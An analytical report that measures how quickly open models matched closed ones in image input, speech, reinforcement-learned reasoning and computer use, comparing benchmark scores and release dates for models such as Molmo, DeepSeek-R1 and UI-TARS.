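DeepMind described an earlier image-reading model, Flamingo, in April 2022 but kept the weights and training data private. Flamingo adds layers to a frozen language model so that text tokens can draw on preceding pictures. Users can mix several pictures into the text, so they can show the model examples, such as four captioned photos before a fifth for it to caption.

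*OpenFlamingo* (Gao, Awadalla and colleagues, 2023) reproduced DeepMind's Flamingo from its published description. It replaced DeepMind's private datasets with two public ones, LAION-2B and Multimodal C4, and used CLIP as the encoder. The report came out in August 2023, about 15 months after DeepMind's paper, but an early version of the model was available by April, when Liu and colleagues compared LLaVA with it.

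The five OpenFlamingo models recovered between 80% and 89% of Flamingo's performance. To get these figures, Gao and colleagues tested each model on seven datasets, with 0, 4, 8, 16 and 32 worked examples. They divided its score in each of the 35 settings by that of the Flamingo model closest in size, and averaged the results. The best figure, 89%, is for the model with 9 billion weights. Individual settings vary a lot, as these scores with randomly chosen examples show:

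| Dataset | Worked examples | Flamingo, 9 billion weights | OpenFlamingo, 9 billion weights | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO (captions) | 0 | 79.4 | 79.5 | 100% |
| VQAv2 (questions about photos) | 32 | 60.4 | 53.3 | 88% |
| TextVQA (reading text in photos) | 32 | 32.6 | 23.8 | 73% |
| HatefulMemes (spotting hateful memes) | 32 | 63.5 | 53.8 | 85% |

The last row shows a problem with using the simple ratio of scores, which ignores what random guessing would achieve. On the HatefulMemes measure, random guessing gets 50. Flamingo scored 13.5 points above that and OpenFlamingo 3.8, so OpenFlamingo achieved only 28% of Flamingo's improvement over guessing, though the ratio of their scores is 85%. The headline figure also compares OpenFlamingo with a mid-sized Flamingo rather than DeepMind's largest, which had 80 billion weights.

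The copy gained less from additional worked examples than the original did. Gao and colleagues suspect the cause was their training data, in which a typical sequence held only two pictures. If so, knowing the architecture wasn't enough, and they also needed DeepMind's collection of web pages.

### Matching GPT-4V

OpenAI published image scores with the GPT-4 announcement, including 77.2% on VQAv2. Open models' scores on VQAv2 are hard to compare with GPT-4's because developers often train these models on the benchmark's training set. CogVLM, an open-weight model from 2023, scored 85% on VQAv2 but only 30% on MMMU, a much harder benchmark.

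*MMMU* (Yue, Ni and colleagues, 2023) contains 11,550 questions from college exams, quizzes and textbooks in 30 subjects. Most are multiple-choice, and nearly all include a picture, such as a chart, a chemical structure or a sheet of music. The paper appeared about two months after ChatGPT gained image input, so its GPT-4V score roughly reflects the model at launch. The models had no worked examples and no training on the benchmark.

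GPT-4V got 55.7% on the 10,500 test questions. LLaVA-1.5, the improved LLaVA of late 2023, got 33.6%, and MiniGPT-4 got 27.6%, against 25.8% for always choosing the most common answer. On these expert questions, the open models that had apparently reproduced image input within weeks did no better than GPT-4 without the pictures, which got 33.8%.

| Model | Weights available | Validation set (900 questions) | Test set (10,500 questions) |
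|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | Never | 56.8% | 55.7% |
| LLaVA-NeXT, 34 billion weights | January 2024 | 51.1% | 44.7% |
| InternVL 1.5 | April 2024 | 45.2% | Not used here |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | September 19, 2024 | 64.5% | Not used here |

Yue and colleagues tested GPT-4V themselves, while the other models' scores come from their developers. Of the three open models, only Alibaba's Qwen2-VL-72B scored higher than GPT-4V. Alibaba published its weights 360 days after ChatGPT's image input launched, having offered the model through an API for the previous three weeks, since late August. Other open-weight models came close to GPT-4V or matched it during the summer of 2024, so 360 days is an upper limit on how long open models took to catch up.

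Developers usually report validation scores, which may overstate their models' ability. The validation questions are meant for choosing settings, so developers can end up fitting their models to them. LLaVA-NeXT trails GPT-4V by 5.7 points on the validation set and by 11 on the test set. But even if Qwen2-VL-72B's score fell as much from validation to test as LLaVA-NeXT's did, it would still be about 58%, higher than GPT-4V's.

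A model can raise its MMMU score without getting better at reading pictures. When Yue and colleagues examined 150 of GPT-4V's mistakes, they attributed 35% to misreading the picture, 29% to missing knowledge and 26% to faulty reasoning. The InternVL scores also suggest that the language model matters. Version 1.2 got 51.6%, more than version 1.5, which had a considerably smaller language model. Some of the year it took to match GPT-4V was probably spent waiting for better open language models.

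### Molmo and data without distillation

By 2024, many of the strongest open vision-language models had been trained on image descriptions written by GPT-4V. In *Molmo and PixMo*, Deitke, Clark and colleagues (2024) argue that this reliance leaves outsiders without the knowledge to build such a model from scratch. Their team, from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, collected new data without using any outside vision-language model.

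Asking people to type long descriptions had worked badly because annotators mentioned only the most obvious things and could paste in an answer from a closed model. So the team had them talk about each picture for 60 to 90 seconds. The recordings were more detailed, took less time to produce and proved that a person had done the work. The team ended up with captions for 712,000 pictures, averaging 196 words each, compared with 11 in COCO. Annotators also marked objects with points, and from this data Molmo learned to count by pointing at each object in turn.

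A language model without image input wrote some of Molmo's training data. It edited the transcripts into captions and drafted answers to annotators' questions, using a caption and any text that OCR software had found in the image. The annotators could reject those answers and ask for changes. Molmo may therefore have copied some of that model's writing, but it didn't learn to interpret images from it.

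The versions with about 7 billion weights ranked between GPT-4V and OpenAI's next model, GPT-4o, both on 11 benchmarks and with human raters. The 72-billion-weight version had the highest benchmark average of the models tested and came second to GPT-4o with the raters. These results are strong evidence that a good open model didn't need to be trained on GPT-4V's output.

How open Molmo is depends on the version. The largest is built on Alibaba's Qwen2, whose training data is private. One of the smaller versions uses the fully open OLMo but relies on CLIP, whose training data OpenAI never released. Deitke and colleagues found that MetaCLIP, an encoder with public data, gave similar results, and they promised a version combining it with OLMo. The first Molmo weights came out on September 25, 2024, which was 366 days after OpenAI announced image input for ChatGPT. The data and training code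 followed later, so the lag for the open recipe is longer.

### Speech

OpenAI also announced speech features months before most users could use them. On May 13, 2024, it demonstrated GPT-4o holding a spoken conversation, with a single model taking in and producing sound directly. ChatGPT's older voice feature used separate models to transcribe the user, write a reply and read it aloud, which was slower and lost the speaker's tone. A small group of subscribers got the new version on July 30, and the wider rollout began in late September.

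Kyutai, a nonprofit laboratory in Paris, released an online demo of its speech model, Moshi, on July 3 and the weights on September 18. Moshi can listen while it talks, so users can interrupt it. The weights came out 128 days after OpenAI's announcement, 50 days after the first subscribers got access and a few days before most of them did. Moshi was a small model and had far less factual knowledge than GPT-4o. Alibaba released Qwen2.5-Omni, which accepts text, images, audio and video and can answer in speech, in March 2025 and replaced it with Qwen3-Omni in September 2025.

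### Furniture assembly in 2026

Open models now routinely accept images, but they still trail on harder visual tasks. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tests whether models can spot mistakes in partly assembled IKEA furniture. Models compare photos of deliberately wrong assemblies with the instructions, according to DoNews' *GPT-6 Astra在宜家家具组装测试中达80%准确率*. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the best score rose from 28% to 80% in the ten months to September 2026, and open-weight models trailed by about seven months. GPT-6 Astra had the top score, and DoNews names Kimi K3 as the open model seven months behind.

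The test uses only 60 photos from three builds, so each photo is worth 1.7 points, and a model that misinterprets one build could fail many photos at once. "About seven months" is therefore a rough figure. It is also a backward-looking gap between models, not a measure of how long a technique took to reproduce. Still, scores are rising so fast that seven months is a large gap, worth about 36 points at the average pace of those ten months.

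### The lag under each test

LLaVA appears twice in the table because it was released with its data and code. It fails the open-weight test for the same reason as Vicuna, the model it is built on. InstructBLIP, which Salesforce released in May 2023, passes because one version uses a Google language model that anyone could download. The starting dates are GPT-4o's for the speech row and GPT-4's for the other rows.

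| Test | Release | Lag from the announcement | Lag from public access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional version | LLaVA | 34 days (1.1 months) | −161 days |
| Open-weight version | InstructBLIP | 48–78 days | −147 to −117 days |
| Score match, on MMMU's validation set | Qwen2-VL-72B | At most 555 days (18.3 months) | At most 360 days (11.8 months) |
| Open recipe, with data written by GPT-4 and base models excluded | LLaVA | 34 days (1.1 months) | −161 days |
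| Open recipe, without data from outside vision models | Molmo | More than 561 days (18.5 months) | More than 366 days (12.0 months) |
| Open-weight version, speech | Moshi | 128 days (4.2 months) | 50 days (1.6 months) |

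## Reasoning trained by reinforcement learning: weights against recipe

DeepSeek published the weights of its reasoning model R1 on January 20, 2025, 130 days after OpenAI released o1-preview. Anyone with enough chips could run R1 that day, but nobody outside DeepSeek could repeat its training, because the company had described the method without releasing the training data or code. A capable reasoning model that outsiders could rebuild from the start of pretraining did not appear until ten months later.

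### Learning from checkable answers

In chat training, a reward model predicts which answer people would prefer. For mathematics, a short program can replace the reward model. The model being trained receives a problem whose answer is known, writes out its working at any length, and puts the final answer in a marked place. The program gives a reward of 1 if that answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, regardless of the working. Training makes the working that led to right answers more likely, and because rechecking a calculation often helps, the model learns to recheck more often.

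Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe the purest case, a model called R1-Zero. They started from DeepSeek's base model V3-Base and showed it no examples of reasoning. They rewarded it for right answers and for placing its working between two markers. Over 10,400 training steps, its score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for strong high school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew much longer, and words such as "wait," "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent.

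The algorithm is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. PPO, the algorithm behind InstructGPT, needs a second network, usually about as large as the model, to guess from a half-written answer how well it will turn out. That is hard when the model may later cross out what it has written. GRPO drops the second network and compares several answers to the same question with one another. The advantage of answer i, which sets how strongly training pushes it up or down, is

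Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the model writes eight answers and two are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each correct answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.58. On an easier question with seven correct answers, each correct answer gets only +0.38 and the wrong one gets −2.65. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, the rewards don't differ, so the model learns nothing from the question.

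Training then maximizes the average of

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A) − βD

Here ρ is the answer's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote it, and the clip function keeps ρ within the limits shown. With ε = 0.2, making a good answer more than 1.2 times as likely adds nothing more to the objective until the model has written a new group of answers. D measures how far the model has drifted from an earlier version, as the penalty in chat training does.

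The method needs a base model that already succeeds sometimes. DeepSeek sampled 16 answers to each problem. A model that solves a problem 15.6% of the time has about a 93% chance of getting at least one of 16 answers right. At a success rate of 1%, that chance falls to 15%, and most of the computing is wasted. This may be part of why Guo and colleagues saw no meaningful gain on AIME when they first tried models with 7 billion and 16 billion weights. They also found that these models repeated themselves as their answers got longer.

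### Three start dates for o1

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1 on September 12, and OpenAI released an early version, o1-preview, the same day. Users saw only a summary of the model's reasoning. OpenAI gave competitive advantage as one reason for hiding the full version. Outsiders therefore couldn't collect o1's reasoning and train on it, as the makers of Vicuna had done with ChatGPT's conversations.

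Alibaba was the first large developer to respond with downloadable weights. Its QwQ-32B-Preview was available by November 27, under a license that allows commercial use (Willison, *QwQ*, 2024). OpenAI released the full o1 to ChatGPT subscribers on December 5, the date of its livestream (VentureBeat, *OpenAI launches full o1 model*, 2024). A retrained version reached the API on December 17, but only for developers spending at least $1,000 a month (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI makes the full version of its o1 reasoning model available*, 2024). Epoch AI's *o1* dates the model to December 17.

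| Start | Date | Lag of QwQ-32B-Preview | Lag of DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 12, 2024 | 76 days | 130 days |
| Full o1 in ChatGPT | December 5, 2024 | −8 days | 46 days |
| Retrained o1 for developers | December 17, 2024 | −20 days | 34 days |

The lag for the technique is 130 days, counted from o1-preview, which already reasoned at length and was available to the public. The 46 days measure only how long OpenAI's best widely available reasoning model had no open rival in mathematics.

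Neither figure is purely the time it took to copy OpenAI. DeepSeek had introduced GRPO in February 2024, seven months before o1-preview. Guo and colleagues put the main training runs at about 198 hours for R1-Zero and 80 for R1, less than twelve days altogether, so most of the 130 days must have gone on something else, such as working out what to run, building V3-Base, or preparing data.

### Mathematics matched before science

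The table uses three tests for which both OpenAI and DeepSeek reported scores. MATH is a set of competition problems easier than AIME. GPQA Diamond has 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, written to be hard even for people with doctorates. The scores for the three open models come from DeepSeek.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 44.6% | 85.5% | 73.3% |
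| o1, as announced in September | 74.4% | 94.8% | 77.3% |
| o1, retrained version of December 17 | 79.2% | 96.4% | 75.7% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 50.0% | 90.6% | 54.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 77.9% | 95.9% | 75.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |

QwQ-32B-Preview beat o1-preview on both mathematics tests after 76 days, but trailed it by 19 points in science. (Alibaba's own figure for GPQA was 65.2%, so the way of running the test matters a good deal here. It would still have fallen short.)

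R1 doesn't match o1-preview on all three tests, because it falls short on GPQA Diamond by 1.8 points, or about four questions. R1-Zero, which DeepSeek released on the same day, does match it on all three, though few people would choose to use R1-Zero because it mixes English and Chinese in its working. The first version of the paper, in January 2025, gave R1-Zero lower scores of 71.0% on AIME and 73.3% on GPQA, but these were still high enough to match o1-preview. The lag for a score match is therefore 130 days with either version's scores.

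Neither DeepSeek model matches the December version of o1 on every test. R1 leads on AIME by 0.6 points, which is less than a fifth of one problem, and trails by 4.2 points in science. R1-0528, DeepSeek's update of May 28, 2025, beats o1 on both, so an open model took at most 174 days to match the full o1.

These leads are less reliable than they look. OpenAI reported a score of 44.6% on AIME for o1-preview in September but 42.0% in December (OpenAI, 2024), a change more than four times as large as R1's lead over o1. AIME 2024 was also public before DeepSeek finished gathering its pretraining text. Guo and colleagues removed about six million texts that overlapped with mathematics test questions, but they concede that their filter can't catch paraphrases. On AIME 2025, which students took after R1's release, R1 scored 75% and o1 scored 80%. A fair summary is that in January 2025 R1 was roughly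 equal to o1 in mathematics and somewhat behind in science. The gap had been much larger the month before, when Epoch AI found that Phi-4, the best downloadable model in its tests when o1 came out, trailed o1 by 20 points on GPQA Diamond.

### What DeepSeek disclosed

The day after the release, Interconnects' *DeepSeek R1's recipe to replicate o1 and the future of reasoning LMs* (2025), a newsletter post by a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, set out how DeepSeek had turned R1-Zero's abilities into a usable model:

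1. Fine-tune V3-Base on a few thousand readable pieces of reasoning, mostly R1-Zero's own work after editing.
2. Run reinforcement learning on checkable problems, with an added reward for staying in one language.
3. Have the resulting model write many answers, keep the correct ones, and fine-tune V3-Base on about 600,000 of them plus 200,000 general examples.
4. Run reinforcement learning again, mixing checkable problems with reward models for helpfulness and safety.

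R1's license lets anyone train other models on its outputs. But Interconnects noted that the release lacked the exact rewards, the software for training at this scale and, most importantly, the questions used in reinforcement learning.

*Nature* published a peer-reviewed version, Guo, Yang and colleagues' *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), 240 days after the weights came out. The longer version of the original paper supplies many of the missing details.

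| Ingredient | January 2025 | Expanded paper |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Public | Public |
| Algorithm and order of the stages | Described | Described |
| Settings, such as ε and the group size | Left out | Given |
| Questions for reinforcement learning | Left out | Counted by subject, with "xxx" where the download address should be |
| Code | For running the model | For running the model |
| Pretraining data of V3-Base | Private | Private |

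Even the expanded account seems inconsistent about how many questions R1-Zero was trained on. Its 10,400 steps used 32 questions each, or about 333,000 in all. Guo and colleagues call this 1.6 passes through the data, which implies a set of about 208,000 questions, but they list fewer than 90,000 reasoning questions. The list may describe only R1's training, and someone trying to reproduce R1-Zero would want to know whether it does.

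The reported cost of R1-Zero, R1 and the fine-tuning data is $294,000, for 147,000 chip-hours at $2 each. This excludes V3-Base and the earlier experiments on smaller models, from which DeepSeek learned that the method would work.

R1 may have learned some of its reasoning from OpenAI's models. Guo and colleagues admit that the web pages used to train its base model, V3-Base, contained many answers written by those models, though they say they didn't add such text on purpose. To test how much this mattered, they applied the same training to Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba had released in August 2024, before anybody could have copied o1. It reached 22.3% on AIME 2024, against 7.9% for the version Alibaba had tuned in the ordinary way. This is good evidence that the method works without reasoning copied from o1, but it doesn't show how much V3-Base benefited from OpenAI's answers.

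### Attempts to repeat the training

Outsiders began almost at once. The best-known projects differ in what they started from and in how much of R1's training they repeated.

| Project | Date | Starting model | What it released | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyZero | January 2025 | Qwen2.5, 3 billion weights | Code and puzzles | Learns a number game |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | February 2025 | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | Weights, data and code | 48% on AIME 2024 |
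| DAPO | March 2025 | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | Data and code | 50% on AIME 2024 |
| Open-R1, first step | May 2025 | Qwen2.5-Math, 7 billion | Weights, data and code | About equal to R1's distilled 7-billion model |
| Olmo 3 Think | November 2025 | Its own base model, 32 billion | Everything, including pretraining data | 77% on AIME 2024 |

TinyZero, from researchers at Berkeley, appeared four days after R1. It trained a model on a game of combining given numbers to reach a target, such as making 24 from 3, 5 and 9. The model learned to try combinations and check them, and the computing cost less than $30. This small-scale reproduction convinced many people that the effect was real, but a model that plays one number game is still far short of o1.

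Open-Reasoner-Zero and DAPO are more serious tests because DeepSeek had run the same experiment. Guo and colleagues applied R1-Zero's training to Qwen2.5-32B and got 47% on AIME 2024, which gave outsiders a score to aim for with the same starting model.

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DAPO*, a project of ByteDance and Tsinghua University, measured the effect of the missing details. Plain GRPO took Qwen2.5-32B to 30%. Four changes brought it to 50%, in half as many steps as DeepSeek had used. One change was to skip questions on which the whole group was right or wrong, since the model learns nothing from them. Another was to raise the upper clipping limit, so that training could increase the probability of unlikely but successful ideas faster. DeepSeek had evidently run into the same issue. In the expanded paper, Guo and colleagues call the clipping limit crucial and give R1's as ε =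 10, far looser than usual, but Yu and colleagues did not have that figure in March 2025. For anyone who had only the January paper, the missing details made a difference of something like 17 points.

The Open-Reasoner-Zero team, from the Chinese developer StepFun and Tsinghua, reached 48% with PPO instead of GRPO. The team set λ, a parameter that controls how far PPO relies on its second network's estimates, to 1. Guo and colleagues later reported that PPO nearly equals GRPO at λ = 1 but does much worse at 0.95, the default in most public code. The choice of algorithm seems to have mattered less than getting such settings right.

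Both projects reproduced DeepSeek's side experiment, on a model one-twentieth the size of V3-Base. Neither repeated the training of R1.

Hugging Face announced Open-R1 in late January 2025 as an attempt to reproduce R1 in three steps: copy R1's distilled models, repeat R1-Zero's reinforcement learning, and take a base model through several stages to a finished reasoning model. Although Hugging Face is well known and had many volunteers, it took four months to finish the first step, which doesn't involve reinforcement learning. In May it released 350,000 solutions written by R1 and a model trained on them.

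Olmo 3 Think is the most complete release, since Ettinger and colleagues published everything from the pretraining text to the reinforcement-learning questions. It scored 77% on AIME 2024, above the score OpenAI announced for o1, but about 58% on GPQA, so it also fits the pattern of open models catching up in mathematics before science. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out that the model did use distillation. Before reinforcement learning, the team fine-tuned it on reasoning written by other developers' open models, which outsiders can download to repeat the step. The team also released smaller models that went straight from base model to reinforcement learning, which help separate what reinforcement learning adds from what the model copied.

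A looser definition of reproduction could give an earlier date. In November 2024, 50 to 79 days after o1-preview, Tülu 3 used reinforcement learning to reward checkable answers, with public data and code. But its developers usually trained for only hundreds of steps, while DeepSeek trained for thousands, and the model didn't learn to reason at length. Tülu 3 doesn't count here because OpenAI was already offering customers a model that did.

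### Why $450 was enough for Sky-T1

Two projects from early 2025 made reasoning models look almost free to train. Sky-T1, released by a Berkeley group on January 10, before R1, cost under $450 and scored 43% on AIME 2024, about the same as o1-preview. Three weeks later, Stanford researchers and their colleagues presented s1, which scored 57% on the same test after 26 minutes of training on 16 Nvidia H100 chips. That is about seven chip-hours, or $14 at $2 an hour.

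Neither project used reinforcement learning. The Berkeley group fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 17,000 solutions generated by QwQ-32B-Preview. The s1 team fine-tuned the same model on 1,000 questions with reasoning from one of Google's Gemini models. They also lengthened the model's reasoning by inserting the word "Wait" whenever it would have stopped. Alibaba and Google had already paid for the training that produced the reasoning, so the $450 covers only the cost of passing that ability on to another model.

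DeepSeek did the same with R1 on a larger scale, fine-tuning six open models on the 800,000 examples from R1's third stage. It released the fine-tuned models on the same day as R1, so in one sense the lag for distilling R1 is zero.

| Model trained on R1's data | AIME 2024 | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion weights | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
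| Llama, 8 billion | 50.4% | 89.1% | 49.0% |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen, 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Llama, 70 billion | 70.0% | 94.5% | 65.2% |
| For comparison: GPT-4o | 9.3% | 74.6% | 49.9% |

The smallest model, which could run on a phone, beats GPT-4o on both mathematics tests but scores 16 points lower in science. A small model can learn to work through a problem, but it can store fewer facts. AIME results alone are therefore misleading, because they suggest that 7 billion weights are enough to match o1-preview.

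The 32-billion row shows both routes starting from the same model, Qwen2.5-32B. DeepSeek's own reinforcement learning reached 47% on AIME, and distillation from R1 reached 72.6%. Distillation takes less compute and, at this size, produces the better model, but Epoch AI argues that developers who want reasoning to work across many kinds of task will still need large-scale reinforcement learning of their own. Alibaba seems to have agreed. Its next model, QwQ-32B, used reinforcement learning and came out on March 5, 2025, 44 days after R1. Willison (2025), in *QwQ-32B*, quotes the company's claim that the model performed comparably to R1.

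### A later step: olympiad proofs

R1 learned from problems with a single checkable answer. Guo and colleagues left mathematical proofs out of its training because a program can't easily tell whether a proof is correct. The next advance at the frontier was in proofs. On July 19, 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems at that month's International Mathematical Olympiad, writing full proofs and earning 35 of 42 points, enough for a gold medal. Google DeepMind announced the same score two days later, and its result was officially graded.

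DeepSeek released the weights of DeepSeekMath-V2 on November 27, 2025, and reported that the model had also solved five of the six problems. To score proofs for the reward, DeepSeek trained a second model to find flaws in them, and a further check to catch flaws that this model had invented. The lag from OpenAI's announcement is 131 days, one day longer than R1's.

R1's 130 days are counted from public access, while the olympiad figure is counted from OpenAI's announcement of a model it had not released. Google began selling a related system in August, but rated that faster version at bronze level on the same problems. The public could probably download a gold-level model before it could rent one, so the lag from public access may well be negative.

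DeepSeek also had an easier test. By November the problems and their solutions had been online for four months, and DeepSeek chose its own graders. Its model also did well on other competitions, including 118 of 120 points on the 2024 Putnam exam, so the olympiad score was unlikely to be luck. But a strict comparison of scores would require a new olympiad.

In 2026 it is harder to find pairs of open and closed models that isolate the effect of reasoning training, because nearly every leading model now includes it. The 64 days Kimi K3.1 Pro took to match Claude Fable 5.1, for example, reflect pretraining, tools and much else besides reasoning.

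### The lag under each test

The first column of lags counts from the introduction date, September 12, 2024. The lag for QwQ-32B-Preview is an upper limit because smaller projects may have come first. Alibaba published little about how it trained that model, so R1 has a separate row as the first major open-weight release whose developer described the reinforcement learning.

| Test | Release | Lag from o1-preview | Lag from full o1 |
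|---|---|---|---|
| Functional version | QwQ-32B-Preview | At most 76 days (2.5 months) | At most −8 days |
| Open-weight version | QwQ-32B-Preview | At most 76 days (2.5 months) | At most −8 days |
| Open-weight version with a described method | DeepSeek-R1 | 130 days (4.3 months) | 46 days (1.5 months) |
| Score match, mathematics only | QwQ-32B-Preview for o1-preview, R1 for full o1 | 76 days (2.5 months) | 46 days (1.5 months) |
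| Score match, mathematics and science | R1-Zero for o1-preview, R1-0528 for full o1 | 130 days (4.3 months) | At most 174 days (5.7 months) |
| Open recipe, reinforcement learning only, base model excluded | Open-Reasoner-Zero | 142–169 days | 58–85 days |
| Open recipe, whole model | Olmo 3 Think | At most 434 days (14.3 months) | At most 350 days (11.5 months) |

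## Computer use: matching a score that keeps moving

Computer use lets a model operate ordinary software as a person does, by looking at the screen and using the mouse and keyboard. Anthropic introduced it in October 2024, and a downloadable model beat Anthropic's first score 91 days later. Two days after that, OpenAI published a much higher score, and open models took another six to seven months to match it. By then the leading closed model was well ahead again.

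### From screenshot to click

In function calling, a developer has to describe each tool in advance. Here the model gets only a pointer and a keyboard, so it can try programs that nobody has adapted for it. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *OpenCUA*, give the example of inserting a table with five rows and two columns into a slide. The exchange runs roughly like this (the coordinates are made up):

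1. The scaffold takes a screenshot, 1,920 pixels wide and 1,080 high, and sends it to the model with the task.
2. The model writes some reasoning and then an action, `click(412, 58)`. The numbers are the distance in pixels from the left edge and from the top, where the Insert menu is.
3. The scaffold clicks there and takes another screenshot, which shows the menu open.
4. The model chooses its next action from the new picture, and the loop continues until it puts out `terminate('success')`.

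Screenshots take up a lot of the context window, so Wang and colleagues keep only three by default, plus a short text record of earlier actions. The model sees nothing between screenshots. Anthropic warned in *Developing a computer use model* that Claude could miss a notification that appeared only briefly.

### Locating and planning

A model using a computer has to plan a long series of steps and find the right spot on the screen, which researchers call grounding. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024) isolated the effect of grounding in *OS-ATLAS*. GPT-4o alone completed 5% of the tasks in OSWorld, the standard test of computer use. It completed 14.6% when it still did the planning but took the coordinates from the paper's open model, OS-Atlas.

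Grounding, the ability to locate items on a screen, isn't enough to complete whole tasks, though. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL-32B and a small OpenCUA model scored similarly on one grounding test, at 46.5% and 45.7%, but on whole tasks Qwen scored about 4% and the OpenCUA model 23%.

Grounding data is fairly easy to collect because a web page's code already lists its buttons and where they are. Wu and colleagues used this and similar information from operating systems to label 13 million items in 2.3 million screenshots. Planning data is harder to collect because somebody has to carry out whole tasks. *UI-TARS* (Qin, Ye and colleagues, 2025), a ByteDance project, started with recorded demonstrations. The team then ran its model on hundreds of virtual machines, kept the good attempts for further training, and had annotators correct some of the bad ones.

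Each correction gave them a pair of actions, one better than the other. They trained on these pairs with direct preference optimization, which makes the better action more likely without a separate reward model. This raised their largest model's OSWorld score from 18.8% to 22.7%.

Reinforcement learning can go further because a program can often check whether a task is done, much as it can check a math answer. OpenAI used reinforcement learning for Operator, and ByteDance Seed (2025) added it in UI-TARS-1.5. But one reward after a hundred clicks gives little information about which click was wrong. The *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025) describes training over many turns in simulated computers and reports that the approach transferred to programming tasks.

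Demonstrations seem to have mattered most for the early open models. Anthropic's researchers, by contrast, were surprised by how well Claude generalized from training on a few simple programs, such as a calculator and a text editor. Claude was already a much stronger general model, which may explain the difference.

### Two launches and an older idea

The introduction date for computer use is October 22, 2024, when developers could first use it in a public beta. Anthropic's *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024) reported that Claude scored 14.9% on OSWorld from screenshots alone (the next-best system scored 7.8%) and 22.0% when it could take more steps.

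OpenAI released Operator to US subscribers of its most expensive plan on January 23, 2025. OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) reports a score of 38.1% for the underlying model.

The lag for a functional version is negative, because outsiders had working code before either launch. OSWorld came out in April 2024 with agents built on existing models, and the best one completed 12.2% of the tasks. That agent must have received more than screenshots, since the record for screenshots alone was still 7.8% in October, but screenshot-only agents existed too.

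### What an OSWorld score measures

*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) collected 369 tasks in web browsers, office programs and other everyday software. For each task, a configuration file puts a virtual machine into a starting state, for example by opening a half-finished document. The agent works until it stops or runs out of steps, and a script then retrieves and checks the relevant files or settings. People completed 72.4% of the tasks.

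A task's setup can fail before the agent does anything. One task asks the agent to insert a picture at the cursor, so the setup program presses the down key eight times to reach the ninth line. If the word processor was still loading, the cursor ended up somewhere else. Websites also changed their layouts or began to block automated visitors, and some grading scripts rejected correct solutions that nobody had anticipated.

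XLANG Lab, which maintains OSWorld, announced a repaired version of the benchmark in *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* on July 28, 2025. About ten people had spent two months working through some 300 reported problems. The lab also began running agents itself, because some developers had modified the tasks and their scores were no longer comparable.

The repairs didn't shift every score in the same direction. For the original test, the table uses the developers' results, including those in FriendliAI's *UI-TARS-1.5-7B*, a copy of ByteDance's model card. The scores from the official reruns come from Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), which reproduces the maintainers' records.

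| Model | Step limit | Original OSWorld | OSWorld-Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS, 72 billion weights | 50 | 24.6% | 25.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100 | 28% | 35.6% |
| Operator's model | 100 | 36.4% | 30.5% |

Operator's model led Claude 3.7 Sonnet by eight points on the original and trailed it by five on the rerun. Some of that change may come from the scaffold, since XLANG Lab had to write its own for the closed models. Whatever the cause, no fixed correction can convert old scores into new ones.

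The step limit matters as much as the version. One step is one action, such as a click. On OSWorld-Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 42.9% with 15 steps, 58.1% with 50 and 62.9% with 100. Operator's 38.1% came from a run with 200 steps.

Steps are also easy to confuse with attempts. *Claude Controls Computers*, a news summary of Anthropic's launch, describes the 15-step result as 15 attempts. An attempt is a complete run at the task, and allowing several raises the score a lot. OpenCUA's largest model rises from 45.0% to 53.2% if one success in three attempts counts as a pass.

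### Whose score is it?

A week after Anthropic's launch, GPT-4o with OS-Atlas came within 0.3 points of Claude's 14.9%. But only OS-Atlas, which located items on the screen, was open. It needed GPT-4o to plan the tasks, so this was another functional version.

UI-TARS, which Qin and colleagues released on January 21, 2025, was the first clear match. Its 72-billion-weight model scored 22.7% with 15 steps and 24.6% with 50, against Claude's 14.9% and 22.0%. Even the 7-billion-weight model beat Claude at 15 steps. The comparison also includes two weaker models that plan and click on their own, Aguvis-72B (10.3%) and a December 2024 version of CogAgent (8.1%), so an open-weight version of the technique existed somewhat earlier.

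The version of UI-TARS-1.5 that ByteDance released for download did not match Operator's score of 38.1%. That version, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, went online on April 16, 2025, and scored 27.5% according to Gitpedia's *UI-TARS*, a copy of the project's documentation. ByteDance announced UI-TARS-1.5 as open source that month with a score of 42.5%, reached in half as many steps as Operator, but that score belongs to a larger model that outsiders could not download. If the larger model counted as an open reproduction, the lag would be 83 or 84 days.

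ByteDance announced UI-TARS-2 on its *UI-TARS* page on September 4, 2025, and the model later scored 53.1% in the official tests. The announcement pointed to a technical report but not to any weights, so UI-TARS-2 doesn't count as an open release.

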